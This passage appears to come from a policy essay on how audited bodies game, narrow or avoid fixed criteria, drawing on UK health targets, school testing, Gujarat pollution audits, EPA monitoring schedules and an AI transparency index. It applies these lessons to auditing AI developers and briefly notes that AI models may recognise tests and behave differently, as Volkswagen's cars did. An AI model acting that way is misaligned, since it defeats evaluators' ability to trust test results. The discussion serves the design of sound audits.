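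Other health targets had similar side effects. Family doctors were supposed to see patients within 48 hours, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many doctors would therefore not book appointments further ahead. Some emergency departments met their target by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. This kept ambulances from answering other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case as an example of the possible consequences.

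These cases show that narrowing can do serious harm, but not how common that harm is. A clinic where patients went blind is more likely to be remembered and reported than one where follow-up appointments went ahead as usual.

### Family doctors and the Quality and Outcomes Framework

In April 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to their results on a published list of 146 indicators. Of these, 76 were clinical, such as the share of a practice's diabetic patients with a recent blood pressure reading. For most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it had met the target for more than 40% of eligible patients, and nothing extra once it passed an upper limit. In 2007 a perfect score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. The designers made the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things.

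*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) drew on the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England that had kept detailed electronic notes since before the scheme. Most studies of narrowing lack such records. The researchers started with 428 possible measures of good care and rejected any that the notes didn't cover, or for which medical advice or record-keeping had changed. This left 23 measures that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not.

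For each measure, the researchers extended the trend from the three years 2000–01 to 2002–03 and compared the projection with what doctors actually did. They also kept the rewarded and unrewarded measures separate. For example, the scheme paid for cholesterol tests for people with heart disease but not for people with high blood pressure, so they left anyone with both conditions out of the unrewarded measure.

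These are five of the 42 measures, as percentages of eligible patients:

| Check in the patient's notes | Rewarded | 2002–03 | 2004–05 | 2006–07 | Projected for 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status, asthma | Yes | 37.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| Cholesterol, coronary heart disease | Yes | 62.2 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 93.2 |
| Cholesterol, peripheral arterial disease | No | 30.7 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 63.8 |
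| Blood pressure, adults aged 25 to 44 | No | 63.9 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| Weight or body mass index, osteoarthritis | No | 57.2 | 67.0 | 76.7 | 69.5 |

In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded measures rose above their trends, while the unrewarded ones as a group stayed on theirs. By the third year, 11 of the 19 unrewarded measures had fallen significantly below their trends. The shortfall was 5.6 percentage points for the group of measures covering tests and readings, and smaller for prescribing. Unrewarded care as a whole was still improving, but more slowly than before. For example, doctors tested the cholesterol of more patients with peripheral arterial disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, in 2006–07 than in any earlier year, but of fewer than the earlier trend implied.

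The result therefore depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Every practice in the country joined at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Replying to critics, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better, but defended their method as the best available without one. They had also tested it by using the first two years to predict the third, and the predictions were close, though a trend that continues for one more year may not continue for four.

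Six of the rewarded measures had also fallen below their trends by the third year, which is another reason for caution. Five of the six were blood tests, as were all seven of the unrewarded tests and readings that fell behind, while blood pressure and weight readings did not fall behind. Growth in blood testing may have been slowing regardless of payment. But that can't be the whole explanation. The five rewarded blood tests missed their projections by at most 2.5 points, and doctors were already doing them for about nine in ten patients, which left little room to improve. Cholesterol testing for peripheral arterial disease missed by 9.5 points when barely half the patients were getting it. Some narrowing probably did occur, but less than the raw shortfall suggests.

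### Why some unrewarded care improved

Eight of the 19 unrewarded measures kept up with their trends or beat them. Weighing patients with osteoarthritis did best, ending an estimated 11.6 points above its trend. A nurse can weigh someone or take their blood pressure during any appointment, and a practice that gets used to doing this for diabetic patients may start doing it for others. In terms of the multitask model, the rewarded work made the unrewarded work easier. A blood test takes more organising, and someone has to act on the result.

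*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Leonard Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found other examples of such "halo effects". Doctors who were paid to record risk factors or give advice on stopping smoking also did so more often for patients the payments did not cover. Earlier research cited by Doran and colleagues also found that, in the scheme's first year, some unrewarded care improved for patients whose condition was on the list, but not for patients with other conditions.

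Doctors' time also seems to have been limited. Patients with rewarded conditions began to see their doctors more often, but research on all patients found no change in the number of consultations. If both findings hold for the same practices, other patients must have been getting fewer appointments. In surveys, patients reported that continuity of care (seeing the same doctor each time) had become slightly worse. Many staff told interviewers that they now paid less attention to unrewarded care and to whatever the patient had come in to discuss. Leonard Ho and colleagues conclude that narrowing probably went further than the 19 measures could show. They may be right, but their only figures for never-rewarded indicators come from the Doran study, so they don't provide a second measurement.

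A health minister might accept all this as a fair trade if patients with the listed conditions benefited, but the evidence that they did is mixed. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent had fallen by 7.7% for conditions on the list, relative to admissions for unrelated conditions. This may reflect better care, but the same gap would appear if care for the unlisted conditions had got worse, and other policies changed in those years too. Deaths from the listed conditions fell no faster than researchers expected from the experience of similar countries.

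### When the payments stopped

Removing an item from a checklist means the work it covered is no longer scored. The UK did this on a large scale when it dropped many of the indicators in 2014, and again when Scotland abandoned the payments in 2016.

*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) summarises the main study of the 2014 change. In that study, Minchin and colleagues (2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them, and found a sharp fall in the recording of patients' body mass index. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) studied Scotland and used England, where the payments continued, as a comparison group, which Doran and colleagues had lacked.

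Leonard Ho and colleagues combined the results of such studies. Median performance on 31 indicators that lost their payments was 10.7 points below expectations after one year and 12.8 points below after three. For the 19 measures that had never been paid, the median after three years of the scheme was only 1.9 points below trend. Doctors seem to have neglected formerly paid work much more than work that had never been paid. Where researchers had figures for both the start and the end of payment, the median gain after three years of payment was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9. The reviewers suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation, or that practices had organised themselves around reporting to the scheme.

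Some of the lost work may never have stopped, however. Three years after payments ended, recorded care had changed by very different amounts:

| Type of indicator | Example | Median change against expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Complex processes | Screening diabetic patients' feet | −46.1 points |
| Simple processes | Measuring blood pressure | −18.0 points |
| Treatments | Flu vaccination | −2.8 points |

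A prescription leaves a record whether or not the scheme pays for it, but advice to a woman with epilepsy about pregnancy is recorded only if the doctor decides to write it down, and few did before the scheme. Leonard Ho and colleagues think the largest falls after payments stopped may partly reflect doctors no longer recording such advice. If so, the payments would have produced a good deal of paperwork, as Power's account of auditing predicts, which stopped when the payments did. Matias and colleagues found that, among people with serious mental illness, the uptake of several physical checks changed immediately both when payments for them ended and when the payments returned.

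If payment had pulled doctors away from unrewarded care, ending it should have let some of that care recover. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, studied the 36 practices in Tower Hamlets, east London, which could leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one meant to promote more holistic care. Of these, 29 left. The researchers judged the effect by the practices' results on the national indicators, which can show how leaving affected scored work but not whether patients got the more holistic care that was the reason for leaving.

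### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass mark can cause narrowing even within a single subject. Suppose a school's rating depends on how many pupils score at least 60 in maths. Amy is on course for 35, Ben for 57 and Chloe for 85, and an extra hour of help each week would raise any one pupil's score by 5 points. Giving the hour to Ben earns the school another pass. Amy or Chloe would learn just as much from it, but the school's rating would stay the same. If the pass mark were 38, only helping Amy would improve the rating.

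Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found this pattern in Chicago's schools after two reforms, the city's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. Both raised reading and maths scores noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the lowest achievers. The evidence for the highest achievers was mixed. The pass mark varied between grades and years, so they could study its effect as well as that of testing in general. They concluded that where officials set the standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities, but they inferred this from scores and did not observe lessons.

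The weakest pupils did not share in the gains, though this does not mean they did worse than before. Not every school system shows this pattern. For example, Burgess and colleagues found little sign of it in the Welsh exam results.

The refusal item on the invented checklist would create the same temptation. A developer whose model refuses 465 of the 500 requests needs only ten more refusals to pass. It could pick the ten requests the model is closest to refusing and leave alone the 25 the model answers most readily, even if those are the most dangerous.

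### Subjects outside the test

Neal and Schanzenbach describe a large body of research in which scholars argue that testing greatly changes how much time teachers spend on different topics. In a study of Chicago, Jacob also concluded that teachers had moved effort away from science and social studies, where results mattered less. This, too, is an inference from pupils' results. A school's timetable would be more direct evidence, but it wouldn't show when a teacher uses a geography lesson to practise reading comprehension.

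Inspectors can see some of this directly. Research published in 2017 and 2018 by Ofsted, the school inspectorate for England, found that some primary schools spent much of the year before the national tests on English and maths. It also found that many secondary schools had cut the general part of the curriculum from three years to two to start GCSE courses early, and some pupils gave up subjects such as history or art at 12 or 13. From 2019 Ofsted gave more weight to the curriculum in its inspections. It had reason to feel responsible for this narrowing, because its own judgements had relied heavily on test and exam results.

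In September 2024 the government stopped Ofsted from giving state schools a single overall grade, such as "good" or "inadequate". In November 2025 Ofsted began issuing report cards with separate grades for several areas of a school's work. Ministers argued that a single grade gave parents too little information and put too much pressure on schools. That pressure had become a national issue after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. Neither argument was mainly about narrowing. It is too early to know whether more grades will protect more of what a school does or just give head teachers more to prepare for.

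### Intensive care and the star ratings

Adult intensive care is one of the few services for which hospitals keep good records of how patients fare. Rowan, Harrison and colleagues (2004), in *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, used these records to check whether an English hospital trust's star rating was related to how well its critically ill patients did. They found no relationship, according to Bevan and Hood.

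The study shows that the stars were a poor guide to work they did not cover. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously bad clinical service. In the 1990s, very high death rates among children having heart surgery in Bristol led to a public inquiry, but deaths of that kind would not have damaged a hospital's star rating. The study isn't quite evidence of narrowing, though people sometimes cite it as such. Patients at three-star hospitals should have done worse if those hospitals had won their stars by neglecting intensive care, or better if the stars had reflected good management throughout the hospital. The study found neither, though the two effects could have cancelled out, and a comparison at one point in time can't show whether care was improving or declining.

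The ratings had no visible effect on intensive care. This may be because managers can't easily use its dedicated beds and specialist staff to shorten the queue for hip replacements. At the eye clinic, new and returning patients competed for the same appointments, and the unscored patients lost out. California's workplace inspections are closer to the intensive care case. They reduced injuries without detectable harm to jobs or sales, perhaps because fitting a guard to a machine takes little away from the rest of the business.

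An AI developer could protect its testing of long conversations in the same way, by giving it a separate team. This wouldn't work if that team and the team working on the refusal score needed the same scarce computing power.

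## Whether independent auditors and unannounced tests reduce gaming

Many of the doubtful figures from England and Chicago came from hospitals, ambulance services and schools that stood to lose from bad results. Two obvious remedies are to use outside auditors and to test without warning. Neither changes the checklist, so if they work, some of the gaming that critics blame on checklists is caused by how auditors are paid or how much auditees know about the test in advance.

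### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and enter the readings in a standard report. Every pollutant has a published limit, so the plant knows what it has to achieve.

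The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the state's pollution regulator, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about $800. At that price, many auditors were probably making up at least some of their readings.

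The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900.
3. They had staff from independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but the visits themselves were unannounced.
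4. In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to how closely the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, the particles in boiler smoke, these are the shares of readings that fell just inside the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it:

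| Plants | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks show that this crowding at the threshold came from false reports, not from plants cleaning their smoke just enough to pass. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor could report a narrow pass for any plant, clean or dirty, without measuring anything, and hope that nobody would check.

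Across all pollutants, about 56% of the back-check readings at plants under the old system were within the limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this gap by 81%, to about 5 points. More honest auditors do not explain the change, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system.

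Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

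However, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them presumably still failed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Plants slightly over the limit faced much milder penalties, so the published limit mattered less to them than the level at which penalties became severe.

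### What made the auditors more honest

Both groups of plants had the same checklist and knew when the auditors were coming, so neither factor can explain why false reports fell by four-fifths. The main fault in Gujarat's audits therefore lay with the auditors' incentives. The experiment does not rule out other problems with the checklist. For example, it did not measure pollution that the limits did not cover, so it cannot show whether plants narrowed their efforts.

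The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment also can't show which mattered most. They argue that some of the changes would not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients, and without back-checks a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

Two findings hint at the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Auditors under the new system reported much higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if another of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that any client could be. The researchers call this second finding tentative.

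The bonus formula also had a weakness. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the usual spread of readings, then averaged across pollutants. An auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another by the same amount could therefore look perfectly accurate. This may not matter in a two-year experiment, but auditors who earn bonuses for many years might learn to exploit it.

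An auditee that is assigned an auditor can still find another way to pay it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a reform in China that assigned each city a firm to run its air pollution monitors. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics, and firms did not work in their home cities. But some cities then signed separate contracts with the firms that were monitoring them. The reform did not lead to such contracts where the official was 58 or older, an age at which promotion was no longer likely. Air pollution fell noticeably around the time of signing. The paper's title suggests that the cities had won over the firms, though the fall in pollution could in principle have had other causes. An AI developer could do something similar by hiring its assigned auditor as a consultant.

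### Auditors who compete for clients

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license private verifiers. He calls them "independent verification organizations", the term used in California's SB 813. The government would set standards for outcomes, and the verifiers would decide how to test whether those standards were met. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients fell short of the standards could lose its licence.

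Freedman mainly argues that the plan separates technical questions from political ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would decide whether a particular model met the standard. He hopes this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Competition is supposed to encourage verifiers to find better ways to measure safety. The plan could also reduce gaming, since a verifier would not have to wait for a new law to replace a test that developers had learned to beat.

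In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects the competition to have the opposite effect, with verifiers doing the least that the government allowed, as quickly and cheaply as possible, because that is what their clients would pay for. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency would not give it the highest rating, the bank could go to another that would. The agencies had government approval, as Freedman's verifiers would.

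In Scholl's view, the agencies were acting in their own interest. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival. He gives a more recent example from accounting, where the auditors of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have also avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few are left. A regulator with only three or four licensed AI verifiers might be equally reluctant to revoke a licence.

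Research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite supports him. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with another paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Gujarat's case is even closer to Freedman's proposal, and it gives reason to doubt that proposal. The state could revoke its auditors' licences, yet under the old system they still gave false passes to more than a quarter of readings. But the regulator hardly looked at their reports, because it assumed they were unreliable. Freedman could reply that licensing would work better if the regulator back-checked a fifth of the results.

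Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, but objects that this would destroy the competition meant to produce better tests. I think the evidence from Gujarat contradicts this objection.

 Auditors there could not compete for clients, but they did compete for the accuracy bonus.

The harder problem for AI is that an accuracy bonus needs a correct answer to compare the auditor's finding with. An engineer can measure the same wastewater again with the same equipment, and a second auditor can rerun the refusal item. But if two auditors disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, a third opinion may not settle who was more accurate.

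Competition between auditors does not always cause visible harm. American hospitals can choose who accredits them, and *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* found very similar results among the clients of two accreditors. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in that many comparisons. However, both accreditors could be equally strict or equally lax, and the hospitals were not assigned to them at random.

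SB 813 gives developers less reason to shop for a lenient verifier than Freedman's plan would, because it offers them no legal presumption. California's November proposals would assign auditors to companies, which would stop the shopping altogether.

Governments could also do the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or compliance was expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

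Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in AI tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle most reviews of governance and security, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for the government's share of the work. The researchers describe who audits what but do not measure which arrangement works best. Public employment does not guarantee honesty, as New York's restaurant inspectors showed.

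### Cleaner air one day in six

An honest auditor can still get a misleading result if the auditee behaves well only during the audit. In Gujarat, a plant could have run its filters on the day of the auditor's visit and switched them off afterwards. The back-check would then have made the auditor's accurate reading look false.

Air monitoring in the United States offers a better way to measure this behaviour. Counties that exceed national limits on particle pollution face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal road funding. An official estimate from 1993 put the yearly cost of monitoring a site at about $41,000 for daily readings and $21,000 for readings every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore let many sites take readings only every sixth day, and it published the dates a year ahead.

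Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the five unmonitored days of the EPA's six-day cycle. Neither natural processes nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so average air quality should have been the same on every day of it.

| Monitoring sites | Pollution on unmonitored days, compared with monitored days |
|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% higher |
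| Every sixth day, after a month above the annual limit | More than 7% higher |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3% higher, which could be chance |
| Every day (days compared by the six-day calendar) | No detectable difference |
| Formerly every sixth day, after the monitor closed | No detectable difference |

The average gap was small, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it grew when a county risked breaking the limit, as one would expect from gaming. Zou found no gap around monitors that followed the same schedule but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. The satellite measures pollution less directly than a ground monitor, because it passes over only once a day and measures the whole column of air above a site, but this should not create a difference every sixth day.

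Pollution seems to have fallen slightly on the one day in six that was monitored, without rising on the other days. The harm was that official averages understated counties' pollution, so some counties may have passed when they should have failed.

A single factory has little reason to time its emissions for the county's benefit, so Zou looked for signs that local governments were involved. Many local governments issue warnings on days with bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. This increase involved only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so it can't be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products. These factories pollute heavily and often run below capacity, so they may find it easier to put off work for a day.

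The results for sites that took readings every third day suggest that more frequent checks can have some of the same effect as unannounced ones. Zou cautions that even this schedule may be open to gaming, because he found a gap at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

Constant monitoring works only if those being audited can't turn it off. Local agencies run many American pollution monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer readings on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. In China, by contrast, *Informed Enforcement* found that introducing real-time monitors led officials to enforce the rules more often against local firms, and that pollution fell.

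Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the diesel cars' pollution controls fully only during them. A surprise test in the same laboratory would have produced the same clean result. Researchers exposed the gaming by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, because hiding the date of a test does not help if the model can recognise the test once it starts.

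### How much secret dates help

For AI companies, the closest work on timing so far is a computer simulation. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that reports a fairness score for its AI system in each of 12 periods. The auditor checks some of the reports and learns the true score for those periods. The researchers chose the company's tactics and based some of the settings on published studies of online platforms in the EU. The results show what could happen under these assumptions and are not evidence of what any company has done.

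The auditor has to allow for chance, and the allowance depends on how many cases the company used to calculate its score. For a reported score p from n cases, the auditor accepts an error of up to

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a score of 0.5, this comes to 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100. A company that adds 0.05 to its true score is therefore caught if it reports on 1,000 cases, but it can avoid detection by reporting on only 100, even if the auditor checks every period.

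The same would apply to the refusal item. Suppose a developer claims a refusal rate of 96% when the true rate is 91%. With 500 requests, the allowance is 1.7 percentage points, so the auditor would detect the exaggeration. With 50 requests, it is 5.4 points, and the auditor would have to accept the claim.

Burnat and Davidson tried requiring at least 500 cases, which reduces the allowance to 0.044 and catches the company at the first audit. But an honest company with a small service might not have 500 cases to report.

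A minimum sample does not prevent gaming when the company knows the audit dates. In one version of the simulation, the auditor checks every third period, or 4 out of 12. A company that knows this can report honestly in those four periods and cheat in the other eight. None of the five auditing methods in the simulation caught this tactic. One was designed to check more often after a suspicious result, but its checks never produced one.

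The simulation did not include dates that the auditor draws secretly, but the company's chance of escaping detection can be calculated. The auditor can choose 4 periods out of 12 in 495 ways. If the company cheats in two periods, it escapes only when all four audits fall in the other ten, which happens in 210 of the 495 cases, or 42%. The last column of this table assumes that each period of cheating is worth 1 to the company, and that an auditor who detects any cheating takes back all the gains.

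| Periods of cheating | Chance of escape if dates are secret | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The company could gain 8 for certain if it knew the audit dates, but when they are secret the most it can expect is 0.85, from cheating in two periods. Keeping the dates secret takes the auditor no extra work. Occasional cheating still has a positive expected gain if there is no fine, but a fine larger than the gain from two periods of cheating would make the company lose on average under every option in the table.

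These figures hold only if every audit of a dishonest period detects the cheating. If an audit detects it only half the time, a company that cheats once escapes detection 83% of the time instead of 67%. If the company can shrink its sample to 100 cases, it always escapes, so keeping the dates secret makes no difference.

Stricter audits also produce more false alarms. In the simulation, about one honest company in six failed at least one of four audits by chance. A more cautious threshold reduced this to 4%, but the auditor then took longer to catch a company that reported the best of several estimates.

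Auditors may find it hard to keep test dates secret from AI developers. They can test a model that is already on sale through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. But testing an unreleased model or examining a model's internals requires the developer's help, so the developer will usually know when the test is happening.

### When to keep the test itself secret

An auditor can also hide the content of a test, which prevents some gaming but has drawbacks. Bank stress tests are an example. A regulator imagines a severe recession and uses a model to estimate how much each bank would lose. Banks with larger estimated losses must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

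Suppose a bank passes if the regulator's model predicts losses of no more than 6% on its loans. One kind of loan would lose 10% in a severe recession, but the model predicts only 4%. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can fill its books with these loans and still pass. If the model is secret, the bank doesn't know which loans to choose.

Now suppose that loans to small firms would really lose 5%, which is safe enough. If the model is published and predicts 4%, the bank makes the loans. If the model is secret, and the bank thinks it is equally likely to predict 4% or 8%, the bank sees an even chance of failing the test and may decide not to make these safe loans.

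Secrecy therefore helps most when a test has blind spots that auditees could exploit, and does most harm when failing has serious consequences and auditees protect themselves by avoiding useful activities. An AI developer facing a secret refusal test might make its model refuse the nurse's question about safe doses in case answering it counts as a failure. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of request that a model should and should not answer, while keeping the specific test requests secret.

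A secret model is also harder to correct, and the US Federal Reserve has moved towards openness partly for this reason. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so it could first consider public comments on its models. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would give it a chance to correct any deficiencies in them.

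The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the proposed changes in final form on 30 September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1. The Federal Reserve will now invite comments every year on its recession scenarios and on any major changes to its models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the rules also settle which models the 2027 test will use. From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two test results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in these requirements without much effect on the total.

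One of the new rules may make gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year instead of one, and only the larger loss will count. A bank that arranged its investments to survive one shock could still do badly under the other.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, opposed the changes, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacked credibility. Bowman's point about errors and Barr's about weakness could both be right, since outsiders who find a mistake in a model can either report it or profit from it. If banks do exploit the published models, their holdings should shift towards assets whose losses the models underestimate. The 2027 test is the first chance to look for this shift under the new rules.

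## How AI companies have responded to fixed criteria

AI companies have faced voluntary scorecards, a weakly enforced city law on hiring software, European audits of large online platforms, and tests they chose themselves, but seldom anything like Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits. These are imperfect substitutes for a safety audit, but they are the nearest thing to field evidence of how the industry behaves when it knows the criteria.

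These cases show a fourth response besides gaming, narrowing and real improvement. This is avoidance, in which a company declines to take part or decides that the rules do not apply to it. English hospitals did not have this option because the government rated them whether or not they agreed.

### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, is the longest record of how AI companies respond to fixed criteria. The researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses, such as the wages it pays the workers who prepare its training data. Developers earn points only for disclosing information, so a company could score well while selling a dangerous model.

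| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

The list stayed the same between the first two editions, so the rise of 21 points must come from the companies or from the way the researchers collected the answers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies released information they had not previously made public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the mean, which would otherwise have been about 44. Companies may have gained some of the other seven points by pointing to public documents that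 the researchers had missed the first time. The second edition also covered some different companies and newer models, which may have raised the mean.

All eight companies scored in both editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index did better the second time, though OpenAI gained only one point. Most of the rise reflects something companies did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card (a document describing a model and its limits) for the model under review while the researchers were still scoring it. Since the index exists to get information published, the part of the rise that companies brought about counts as improvement.

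Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Scores for disclosure about data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies stated that they used no outside workers. Among the other companies, the score was 36%. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data, which could expose a company to lawsuits, fell from 20% to 7%. Companies seem to have disclosed more where doing so was easy or carried little risk.

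### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The mean then fell by 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reversing the previous year's progress. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* was still reporting on this edition and advised readers to interpret the fall cautiously because the criteria had changed.

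The companies had changed too. The scores that Wan and colleagues publish for individual companies make it possible to compare like with like:

| Companies compared | Mean in 2024 | Mean in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

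The average score fell mostly because the mix of companies in the index changed. The four newcomers averaged about 21 points, with xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14 each, while the five companies that left had averaged about 63. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, the average barely changed, even though the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

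The average change of −2 combines large rises and falls. IBM rose from 64 points to 95, while Meta's score fell by about half. Some companies also withdrew information they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used for training, yet came third overall. The new list of indicators can't explain these withdrawals, because the companies had answered the same questions before. Wan and colleagues connect the withdrawals with the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market.

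The researchers had good reason to change the list, because under the original wording a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms too broad to be useful, such as "text generation". Under the new wording, the company must say which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. This makes the point harder to earn without real disclosure, but it also breaks the comparison with earlier years. Anyone who runs a checklist for long enough will face the same choice, because keeping the list unchanged makes results easier to compare but gives companies more time to learn its weaknesses.

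### Companies that would not be scored

The index shows avoidance more clearly than gaming. In 2024, the researchers asked 19 companies to submit a report, and 14 agreed. A year later they asked 23, and only seven agreed. Microsoft, which had taken part before, declined, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

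The researchers used public documents to write reports for six of the companies that did not submit their own. These companies scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own reports. Part of this gap comes from the method, since an outsider cannot find information that a company has never published. To check whether the companies were also less open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5, so the companies that did not submit reports were less open even where the method made no difference.

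The researchers did not score ten companies that declined to take part. Declining did not hurt those companies in the rankings, while a company that took part and answered badly would have appeared near the bottom. A regulator who relies on volunteers should therefore expect the published average to make the industry look better than it is.

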